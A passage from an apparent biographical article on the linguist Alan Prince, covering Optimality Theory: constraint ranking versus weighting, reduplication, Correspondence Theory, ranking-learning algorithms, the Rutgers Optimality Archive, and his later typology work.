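In *kat*, weights would give the same results as ranking. Each candidate has one violation, so the one that violates the lightest constraint wins. In an earlier note, *Anything Goes* (2002), Prince had worked out when any set of weights that gives higher-ranked constraints more weight will produce the same results as ranking.

Ranking and weighting can give different results when one candidate violates a high constraint once and another violates a lower one several times. Prince (2007), in *Let the decimal system do it for you*, uses two constraints, C1 above C2. Candidate *a* violates only C2, twice, and candidate *b* violates only C1, once. Under ranking, *a* wins. With weights of 2 for C1 and 1 for C2, the candidates tie at 2 penalty points each. Raising the weight of C1 to 3 makes *a* win, by 2 points to 3, but a third violation of C2 would restore the tie and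 a fourth would make *b* win. Whatever weight C1 has, enough violations of C2 can outweigh a single violation of C1.

In any finite set of data, there is a maximum number of times that a candidate violates a constraint. Weights can therefore always imitate a ranking if they grow fast enough from one constraint to the next. For example, weights of 1, 3 and 9 are enough for three constraints when no candidate violates any of them more than twice. Prince did not think this made the theories equivalent. A grammar covers an unlimited number of forms, and weights that fit a sample may fail on a word outside it.

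He did find a way to turn violations into numbers that always preserve the ranking. He wrote a 1 for each violation, added a 0 after each constraint, and put a decimal point in front. Candidate *a* becomes 0.0110 and candidate *b* becomes 0.100, so *a* wins because its number is smaller. More violations of C2 would only add digits further to the right, so *a*'s number can never reach 0.1. The amount a violation adds to the number depends on how many violations the candidate already has, so these are not weights in the usual sense.

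The difference also affects cases with few violations. Suppose that one candidate violates only C2, three times, a second violates C1 and C2 once each, and a third violates only C1, three times. Under ranking, the first wins if C1 is on top and the third wins if C2 is, so the second never wins. With equal weights, the second wins because it has two violations in total and the others have three. Ranking therefore allows fewer possible outputs. Five constraints can be ranked in 120 ways, so one input can have at most 120 different winning patterns of violations, whereas 1,001 patterns have a total of exactly ten violations.

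Prince and Smolensky preferred ranking for this reason. In *Science* they wrote that many sets of weights would not produce a possible human language, but they gave no example. Phonologists still disagree about whether real languages avoid compromises of this kind.

### The link to neural networks

The 1993 manuscript has one section called "Why Optimality Theory has nothing to do with connectionism" and another called "Why Optimality Theory is deeply connected to connectionism". In their *Science* article, Prince and Smolensky explain how both can be true by comparing their theory to thermodynamics, which describes heat without mentioning molecules, although physicists can explain much of it by how molecules behave. Similarly, linguists can use Optimality Theory without modelling neurons, but the workings of a network might explain why grammars have the properties they do.

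On this view, networks explain why a grammatical form is the best of several competitors, why constraints conflict and can be violated, and why learning a grammar means adjusting the relative strength of constraints. Prince and Smolensky also describe how a network can store the structure of a sentence. It multiplies a pattern of activity for "big dogs" by a pattern for "left-hand position", does the same for "bite" and the right-hand position, and adds the results. This answers part of the 1988 complaint that networks represent words only as bundles of features.

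Prince and Smolensky say that neural networks do not yet explain strict ranking or the universality of the constraints. This is a large gap, since strict ranking is what separates Optimality Theory from the older Harmonic Grammar. The argument from neural computation supports Harmonic Grammar at least as well. According to Pater, the collaboration was largely a search for better theories of constraints in linguistics, but also an attempt to find a basis in neural networks for symbolic theories.

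The *Science* article also applies the theory to the question of why children understand much more than they can say. A child who says *ta* for *bat* still recognises *bat* when an adult says it. Prince and Smolensky propose that a single ranking, with markedness above faithfulness, accounts for both, so the child doesn't need separate grammars for speaking and listening. When the child speaks, different pronunciations of the stored word *bat* compete, and the simple *ta* wins. When the child listens, the pronunciation is fixed and different stored words compete. They all violate markedness equally because they all have the pronunciation *bat*, so the word most faithful to that pronunciation wins, which is the right one.

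Learning then consists of reranking the constraints. Smolensky and Bruce Tesar proved that a learner needs at most *n*(*n* − 1) informative examples to find a correct ranking of *n* constraints. Ten constraints have more than 3.6 million possible rankings, but the learner needs no more than 90 such examples. The proof assumes that the learner knows the full structure of each example, including groupings such as feet, which nobody can hear directly. Learners that have to infer this structure often succeed in simulations, but they are not guaranteed to succeed in general.

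### The reception

The theory spread through American phonology almost at once. The 1993 manuscript already lists more than twenty works that use it, some still in preparation, on languages from Biblical Hebrew to Cantonese. *On the rapid expansion of optimality theory* gives three reasons: Prince and Smolensky worked hard to publicise the theory, some phonologists felt that their field was stagnating, and people were just beginning to distribute papers over the internet. Prince's free online archive, founded in 1993, helped with this distribution.

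The theory also suited phonologists' existing work. They had accumulated many constraints on syllables, feet and words, including those of McCarthy and Prince, but these often had exceptions. Ranking let them keep a constraint general and still account for its exceptions.

Elan Dresher, a phonologist at Toronto, made fun of the speed of the change. *The Rise of Optimality Theory in First Century Palestine* (Dresher 1996) retells a Talmudic story about whether to offer the Passover sacrifice when Passover falls on the Sabbath. The sage Hillel draws a table of ranked constraints to show that the sacrifice takes precedence over the Sabbath. The elders prefer their ordered rules and reject his arguments all day, until he mentions that he heard the answer from two famous teachers.

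Syntacticians were less receptive, although Jane Grimshaw and others developed an Optimality Theory of sentence structure. One likely reason is that Chomsky was taking syntax in a different direction at the time. His Minimalist Program, also from 1993, had its own principles of economy, and Prince and Smolensky noted that his recent proposals resembled theirs. Another difficulty is that the definition of "optimal" normally gives every competition a winner, but some meanings seem to have no grammatical expression in a given language. Phonologists meet this problem less often, because speakers can usually pronounce a word somehow.

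### Objections and replies

Morris Halle, co-author of *The Sound Pattern of English*, objected to faithfulness in 1995. He called it "at best an ineffective principle" because surface forms differ from underlying forms in every language. Prince replied that Halle was applying an older standard, under which any violation makes a constraint false. In Optimality Theory, a constraint can be overridden in some cases and still determine the outcome in others. The example of *kat* supports Prince. Without Parse and Fill, No-Coda would not distinguish between *ka*, *kata* and silence, since none ends in a consonant.

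The more lasting objection in Dresher's satire is that Hillel has to assume the Passover constraint outranks the others, because he cannot derive this from the theory of ranking. Dresher concludes that with either rules or constraints, "you still have to have a theory of sacrifices". In phonology, this would be a theory of which constraints exist. If linguists can add a constraint whenever an analysis needs one, the claim that all languages share the same set is much weaker. Calculating every ranking provides some protection, because a constraint added for one language may predict impossible languages under other rankings.

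The most persistent dispute concerns the order of rules. In the introduction to a 2008 volume, Nevins and Vaux contrasted the rule-based tradition of Chomsky and Halle with that of Prince and Smolensky. In his own chapter, Vaux argued that phonology must be serial and rule-based. The best-known evidence for his view is opacity, in which a sound change depends on a stage that is not visible in the output.

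Many Canadians, for example, start the vowel of *write* higher than that of *ride* because a voiceless consonant follows it. They keep the raised vowel in *writer*, even though the *t* there has become a quick voiced tap, the same sound as the *d* in *rider*. Two ordered rules describe this easily. The first raises the vowel before a voiceless consonant, and the second turns *t* into a tap. A grammar that only compares finished outputs has trouble because, once the *t* is a tap, no voiceless consonant follows the vowel, so raising it violates faithfulness with no benefit. If the grammar has only the constraints needed for *write* and for the tap, no ranking of them selects the correct form.

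In 1993 Prince and Smolensky also described a variant called harmonic serialism, in which Gen makes one change at a time. The best result goes back into Gen, and the process repeats until no change brings an improvement. They concentrated on the single-step version but thought it too early to decide between the two. McCarthy later developed harmonic serialism into a full theory. It works well for languages that delete unstressed vowels, because the grammar can assign stress in one round and delete vowels in the next.

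It doesn't solve *writer*, however. In the first round, tapping removes both the *t* between vowels and the voiceless consonant after the low vowel, while raising would fix only the second problem. Tapping therefore comes first, and the vowel never rises. Kiparsky's Stratal Optimality Theory solves this by giving stems, words and phrases their own rankings, which apply in that order. The vowel rises in *write* at an early level, and the tap appears only at the phrase level. But this brings back some of the ordering that the 1993 theory had made unnecessary, which Vaux's side can fairly count as a concession.

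Many phonologists have returned to weights because speakers often alternate between two outputs for the same input, whereas an ordinary ranking gives only one. In Maximum Entropy Grammar, which Sharon Goldwater and Mark Johnson introduced to phonology in 2003, the penalties determine the probability of each output. With penalties of 2 and 5, *batán* would occur about 95 percent of the time and *bátan* about 5 percent. The mathematics is close to that of neural networks, and the same methods can train both.

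Pater thinks progress in research on learning also weakens the case for universal, innate constraints. In 2008, Bruce Hayes and Colin Wilson built a model that chooses its own constraints while it learns which words are possible in a language. If learners can do this, languages might share constraints because people have similar mouths, ears and experience, rather than because the constraints are innate.

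Recent work often keeps the competition between candidates but changes how the grammar chooses the winner. Hayes and Kaplan (2023), in *Zero-weighted constraints in Noisy Harmonic Grammar*, study a theory in which the constraint weights vary slightly at random each time a speaker uses them. They place their work in a tradition, beginning with Optimality Theory, that uses a theory's formal properties to make precise predictions about possible languages. Smolensky, now at Johns Hopkins and Microsoft Research, still works on combining symbols with neural networks. Harvard's *Whatmough Lecture XVIII* describes both Optimality Theory and Harmonic Grammar as "grounded in neural computation".

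## Research, teaching and honours at Rutgers, 1993 to the present

Prince joined the linguistics department and the Center for Cognitive Science at Rutgers in 1992. The following year, as he and Smolensky began to circulate their manuscript, he set up an online archive where anyone could post work on the new theory.

### The Rutgers Optimality Archive

The Rutgers Optimality Archive began, by its own account, as a file server that users operated by typing commands. In 1996 a graduate student, Mike Strickland, wrote the software for a website. Baković and Prince announced in *URL for Rutgers Optimality Archive* (1996) that the archive then held about 150 articles, working papers, dissertations and sets of handouts. By 2010 it had more than 1,100 items. Rutgers University has reported over 600 contributors and 140 dissertations. The archive's own total up to 2022 is about 1,400 papers.

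Anyone can download papers from the Rutgers Optimality Archive for free, and anyone who works on Optimality Theory or a related theory can contribute. The archive's *ROA Policies* describe the papers as "unedited, unreviewed, unhouseled, unaneled", borrowing the last two words from the ghost in *Hamlet*, who died without the last rites. Under the policies, posting a paper is equivalent to mailing a typescript to colleagues, so authors can still publish it in a journal.

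The archive made a practical difference in the theory's first years. Ashley, Disch and colleagues (2010), in *How many constraints are there*, searched four leading journals from 1993 onwards and found no articles using the theory before 1995. Phonologists who relied on those journals would have started two years late. The archive's drawback is that its papers are not reviewed. Many are preliminary drafts, which is partly why Ashley and colleagues took their data from the journals instead.

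Eric Baković, one of Prince's doctoral students, managed the archive day-to-day until 2014, when Natalie DelBusso took over. The staff list gives Prince's position as "Capo di tutti i capi". Hackers forced the archive offline in 2011, and a simplified site kept the papers available until the rebuilt version opened in October 2012. Baković (2012) announced the reopening in *The Rutgers Optimality Archive Returns*.

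### Edges

Meanwhile, Prince and John McCarthy were rebuilding their theory of word formation with ranked constraints. Their paper *Generalized Alignment* (1993) defined their first general tool, a type of constraint that specifies two kinds of unit and an edge of each. The specified edge of every unit of the first kind must fall in the same place as the specified edge of some unit of the second kind.

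One such constraint requires every word to begin with a foot. English speakers stress the place name *Tatamagouchee* on the first and fourth syllables. Counting back from the main stress in pairs would put the weaker stress on the second syllable, but then the word would not begin with a foot.

The units can also be pieces of words. Tagalog has an affix *um* that belongs at the beginning of a verb, as in *um-aral*, "teach". In *sulat*, "write", it moves inward to give *s-um-ulat*, because *um-sulat* would have an *m* at the end of a syllable. In Ulwa, a language of Nicaragua, *ka*, "his", follows the main foot of the noun, so it comes at the end of *bas-ka*, "his hair", but in the middle of *siwa-ka-nak*, "his root".

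Earlier theories had separate procedures for building feet and for placing affixes like these. McCarthy and Prince pointed out that the conditions on the finished words all have the same form, although the procedures have nothing in common. The approach works only if constraints can be violated, since most Tagalog verbs begin with a consonant and so cannot have *um* at the very front.

The Tagalog analysis also relies on measuring distance. *Sumulat* and *sulumat* both have *um* in the wrong place, but *sumulat* wins because *um* is one sound from the edge instead of three. In 1997 Jason Eisner showed that such constraints can make absurd predictions. Suppose every syllable must align with the one syllable that carries a high tone, and the grammar adds up the distances. In a five-syllable word, a tone on the first syllable gives 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, while a tone on the third gives 2 +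 1 + 0 + 1 + 2 = 6. The best place for the tone is therefore the middle of the word, whatever its length. Languages do not seem to place tones this way.

McCarthy came to reject such constraints, arguing that a constraint may count several violations in one word but may not measure how bad each one is. He posted this argument as *Against Gradience*, then withdrew it in favour of a 2003 article, *OT Constraints Are Categorical*. According to Ashley and colleagues, this meant rejecting many of the alignment constraints he had invented. His objection does not apply to a constraint that only checks whether two edges coincide.

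There is also a historical explanation for affixes like *um*. In *The Morphology and Phonology of Infixation*, Yu argues that they stay near the edges of words because they were once ordinary prefixes and suffixes. Linguists still use alignment constraints, however. Zukoff (2021), for example, ranks them to explain the order of a word's parts.

### The emergence of the unmarked

Linguists call a structure "unmarked" if it is the simpler or more basic option, such as a syllable without a final consonant. In *The emergence of the unmarked* (1994), McCarthy and Prince argued that No-Coda, the constraint against final consonants, is active even in a language that allows them, and that reduplication can reveal its effects.

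Their clearest case is Balangao, a language of the Philippines. It expresses repetition by copying the first two syllables of a word, leaving off the second syllable's final consonant, so *taynan*, "be left behind", gives *ma-tayna-taynan*. The copy of *tagtag*, "run", is *tagta*, which keeps the first *g* even though that *g* also ends a syllable.

Two constraints on copying explain the difference. Max requires the copy to include every sound of the base (the word it copies), and Contiguity forbids it to skip sounds in the middle. Balangao ranks No-Coda between them:

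| Copy and base | Contiguity | No-Coda | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| *tagtag-tagtag* | | \*\*\*\*! | |
| → *tagta-tagtag* | | \*\*\* | \* |
| *tata-tagtag* | \*! | \*\* | \*\* |

*Tata* avoids both final consonants but skips a *g*, so Contiguity eliminates it. Of the other two candidates, *tagta* has one fewer syllable with a final consonant, and its incomplete copying violates only the lowest constraint. The base keeps its final *g* because Parse, which penalises the loss of stored sounds, outranks No-Coda. Parse doesn't affect the copy because the copy has no stored sounds. Another constraint rules out forms such as *tabu-tagtag*, in which the copy replaces the missing material with sounds that the base lacks.

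The length of the copy has a similar explanation. If every syllable must belong to a foot and every foot must be at the edge of the word, the best possible word is a single foot, normally of two syllables, so McCarthy and Prince no longer needed a template specifying two syllables.

The same idea can explain where a copy goes. In Timugon Murut, spoken in Malaysia, *bulud*, "hill", becomes *bu-bulud*, but *ompodon*, "flatter", becomes *om-po-podon*. A copy at the front, *o-ompodon*, would add another syllable that begins with a vowel. The constraint against such syllables outranks the one that aligns the copy with the start of the word. Orokaiva *u-hu-huke*, which McCarthy and Prince had divided wrongly in 1986, fits the same pattern.

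Chomsky had asked why all words do not end up as the same ideal syllables, perhaps *baba*, if grammars choose the best form. McCarthy and Prince called this reasoning the "Fallacy of Perfection", because it leaves out the constraints that preserve the differences between stored words.

Juliette Blevins raised a more specific objection, based on Pacific languages whose copies seem more complex than they need to be. In Tuvaluan, for instance, reduplication produces long consonants at the beginning of words, and copies in Hoava can end in consonants. *Bugotu and Cheke Holo reduplication* (2008) replies that the theory can accommodate these patterns, but each such analysis needs some other constraint to outrank the one against the complex structure. The evidence from Balangao therefore better supports the claim that hidden constraints can surface than the prediction that they will.

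### Correspondence Theory

The 1994 analysis used one set of constraints, Parse and Fill, for stored words and another, Max and its relatives, for copies. A year later, McCarthy and Prince merged the two sets in *Faithfulness and reduplicative identity*. Under the older approach, a deleted sound stayed in the output but was not pronounced. In the new Correspondence Theory, the input and output are separate strings of sounds, and each candidate includes links between them. The base and its copy are linked in the same way.

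The constraints apply to these links. *A Set of Constraints on the Correspondence Relation*, an appendix to the 1999 version of the work, lists Max as the successor of Parse and Dep as the successor of Fill. Max requires every sound in the first string to have a partner in the second, and Dep requires every sound in the second to have a partner in the first. Ident requires partners to have the same phonetic features. If the input is *kat*, the output *ka* violates Max and *kata* violates Dep. Each constraint has one version for inputs and outputs and another for bases and copies, and a language can rank the two versions separately.

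McCarthy and Prince justified the merger by listing similarities between copying and pronunciation. A partial copy resembles a word that has lost sounds. In Diyari, an Australian language, whole words lose consonants at the end but keep them in the middle, as the Balangao copy does.

The theory also explains how a sound change can affect both halves of a reduplicated word when only one half meets the conditions for it. Javanese does not allow *h* between vowels. In simplified spelling, *bedah*, "broken", doubles as *bedah-bedah*, but with the suffix *-e* it becomes *beda-beda-e*. Only the second *h* would be between vowels, but keeping the first, as in *bedah-beda-e*, would make the halves different. In Javanese, the ban on *h* between vowels and the requirement that the halves match both outrank faithfulness to the stored word, so both *h*'s disappear.

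Ordered rules can handle this case by deleting *h* before copying. Malay is harder for them. Its vowels become nasal after a nasal consonant, and in the doubled form of *angen*, "wind", both *a*'s are nasal. The second *a* follows the *n* at the end of the first half, but nothing nasal precedes the first. If copying comes first, only the second *a* becomes nasal. If nasalisation comes first, the word's only *a* has no nasal before it, so neither *a* in the doubled form is nasal. McCarthy and Prince took such cases as evidence that the grammar evaluates both halves together.

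In Morphological Doubling Theory, Sharon Inkelas and Cheryl Zoll deny that either half of a reduplicated word ever depends on information found only in the other, as Zukoff (2023) explains in *Reduplicant Shape Alternations in Tawala*. In 2012, McCarthy himself and two colleagues replaced the constraints on copies with copying operations that apply in steps. For stored words, however, phonologists generally adopted the constraints Max, Dep and Ident.

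McCarthy and Prince had started their collaboration with the idea of the template, but in their 1999 paper *Faithfulness and identity in prosodic morphology* they no longer treated it as a linguistic object. Instead, they derived the shapes of copies from general constraints on words, feet and syllables.

### Learning a ranking

Bruce Tesar had worked with Smolensky in Colorado on how a learner could discover a ranking. His *Curriculum Vitae* (Tesar 2024) dates his move to Rutgers to 1995 and lists joint papers with Prince from 1999.

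Their work is easiest to follow in a notation that Prince introduced in 2000. Each row compares a winning candidate with a loser. A constraint gets W if it favours the winner, L if it favours the loser and e if it treats them equally. If *kat* surfaces as *ka*, the rows are:

| Comparison | No-Coda | Fill | Parse |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ka* beats *kat* | W | e | L |
| *ka* beats *kata* | e | W | L |

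Prince calls the information in such a row an elementary ranking condition, which requires some constraint with a W to outrank every constraint with an L. Tesar and Smolensky's procedure, Recursive Constraint Demotion, starts by putting every constraint without an L at the top. In this example, those are No-Coda and Fill. It then crosses out the rows in which any of those constraints has a W, and repeats the process with the remaining constraints and rows. Here the first pass crosses out both rows, which leaves Parse at the bottom. If every remaining constraint has an L at some stage, no ranking fits the data.

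A child learning a language without final consonants, however, hears only words like *ka*, which every ranking of these constraints allows. A child who ranked No-Coda at the bottom would wrongly accept *kat* as a possible word, and nothing they heard would correct the mistake. In *Learning phonotactic distributions*, first issued in 1999, Prince and Tesar proposed that learners rank markedness constraints as high as the data permit and faithfulness constraints as low as possible. A child who starts with No-Coda ranked high can move it down after hearing *kat*.

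Prince and Tesar next asked how a learner finds underlying forms, the forms of words stored in memory. In German, *Rad*, "wheel", and *Rat*, "council", sound alike because German does not allow a *d* sound at the end of a word, but the plurals *Räder* and *Räte* differ. Prince and Tesar suggested that a learner first works out which sound patterns the language allows, then uses them to choose underlying forms. A learner who knows that final *d* becomes *t*, while *t* between vowels stays as it is, can conclude that *Rad* has an underlying *d*. This assumes the learner has already recognised *Rad* and *Räder* as forms of one word.

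### The logic of ranking arguments

In *Entailed Ranking Arguments* (2002), Prince then gave three rules for working out what follows from a set of rows. The most important, which he called fusion, combines rows column by column. The result in each column is L if any of the combined rows has an L there, W if there is a W and no L, and e if all the entries are e.

Suppose a linguist claims that a language shortens *kat* to *ka* but leaves *pat* unchanged. With the constraints in the order No-Coda, Fill, Parse, the first word gives the row (W, e, L). The second gives (L, e, W), since *pat* has to beat *pa*. Fusing the two rows gives (L, e, L). To satisfy this row, a constraint with a W would have to outrank No-Coda and Parse. No constraint has a W, so no ranking works, and the linguist must add a constraint or change the stored forms.

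That contradiction is easy to see without calculation, but others are spread over several rows. Any two of the rows (W, L, e), (e, W, L) and (L, e, W) are compatible, but all three together rank the first constraint above the second, the second above the third, and the third above the first. Their fusion is (L, L, L). A set of rows is contradictory exactly when some subset of it fuses into a row with an L and no W.

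Suppose a compromise candidate violates C1 and C2 once each, while one rival violates only C1, three times, and the other violates only C2, three times. Fusion also shows why no ranking of the two constraints selects the compromise. To win, it must satisfy both (L, W) and (W, L), which fuse into (L, L), and no ranking can satisfy that.

The other two rules weaken a row. If C1 outranks both C2 and C3, it outranks C2, so an L can become e. If C1 outranks C3, then at least one of C1 and C2 outranks C3, so an e can become W. Prince found that logicians already knew this system. It corresponds to RM, which developed from the study of relevance logic, a family of logics that require premises to be relevant to their conclusions.

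In *Ranking and necessity*, Brasoveanu and Prince (2010) turned these results into a procedure that finds exactly what a set of data requires. Adrian Brasoveanu had started on the problem in a 2003 manuscript at Rutgers. An example in *Fusional Reduction*, also by Brasoveanu and Prince, has the rows (W, L, W) and (e, W, L). The first row leaves open whether C1 or C3 outranks C2. The second puts C2 above C3, so C1 must outrank C2. Fusing the rows gives (W, L, L), which also puts C1 above C2, and the only possible ranking is C1, C2, C3.

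### Software and whole typologies

Hand calculation soon becomes impractical, because even a modest analysis can involve thousands of rankings. Ashley and colleagues counted 1,666 different constraints in work from 1993 to 2008, though no single version of the theory would accept them all. Prince had helped to propose at least 151 of them.

Prince, Tesar and Nazarré Merchant developed OTWorkplace, a program that runs in Excel. The 2015 version on his Rutgers University page can find candidates that never win, test whether an analysis is consistent, reduce its ranking conditions and draw them as a diagram. It also calculates the typology, meaning all the languages a set of constraints allows. Prince took the program to Santa Cruz, where UCSC linguists called it a "nifty Excel-based tool" for checking the soundness of analyses. The program cannot check whether they have chosen the right constraints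 or overlooked a candidate.

In *Implication & Impossibility in Grammatical Systems* (2006), Prince used ranking conditions to work out which patterns can occur together in one language. He later studied how a typology is organised, working with Birgit Alber and DelBusso. Their approach, property theory, describes each grammar as a series of choices between opposite rankings.

Two ranking choices distinguish the three languages in the *kat* example. The first is whether No-Coda outranks the lower of Parse and Fill. If it doesn't, *kat* stays as it is. If it does, the language has to change the word, and the second choice, between Parse and Fill, determines whether it drops the consonant or adds a vowel. These choices match observable differences in whether a language allows final consonants and, if not, how it avoids them.

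Linguists usually calculate a typology from a sample of inputs, but an input outside the sample might split one of the typology's languages into two. In 2015 Alber, DelBusso and Prince looked for a "universal support", a set of inputs guaranteed to reveal every distinction the constraints can make.

Prince retired that year but continued this work. In *Representing OT Grammars* he compared the tables and diagrams linguists use for rankings and asked which are accurate. The Rutgers Optimality Archive lists two contributions from March 2021. One is an introduction to property theory, written with Alber. The other is *The Mother of All Tableaux*, written with Merchant, on the order and geometry of typologies. In this geometry, the six rankings of three constraints form the corners of a hexagon. Each side joins two rankings that differ by swapping neighbouring constraints, and each of the three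 *kat* languages occupies two adjacent corners. A paper with Alber on how sentence structure relates to prosody followed in March 2022.

### Students and honours

Baković finished his doctorate under Prince in 2000 with *Harmony, Dominance and Control*, a study of vowel harmony, in which the vowels of a word must share a feature. In some languages the stem determines that feature, and in others one value of the feature prevails wherever it occurs. Baković is now a professor at the University of California, San Diego. Other students in the department, including Merchant and DelBusso, became Prince's collaborators. Merchant's 2008 dissertation was about how learners discover underlying forms, and DelBusso worked on property theory.

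Prince held a Guggenheim Fellowship in 1998 and taught as a visitor in Amsterdam, Verona and Canberra, among other places. In June 2006 colleagues published an online festschrift, *Wondering at the Natural Fecundity of Things*, in which Pinker recalled his work with Prince on the past tense. Rutgers gave Prince its trustees' award for excellence in research in 2007 and named him Board of Governors Professor of Linguistics in December 2010. When Prince retired in 2015, Baković compiled an online collection of tributes and short papers, the *Short 'schrift for Alan Prince*, which colleagues presented to him at a workshop on typology at Rutgers.
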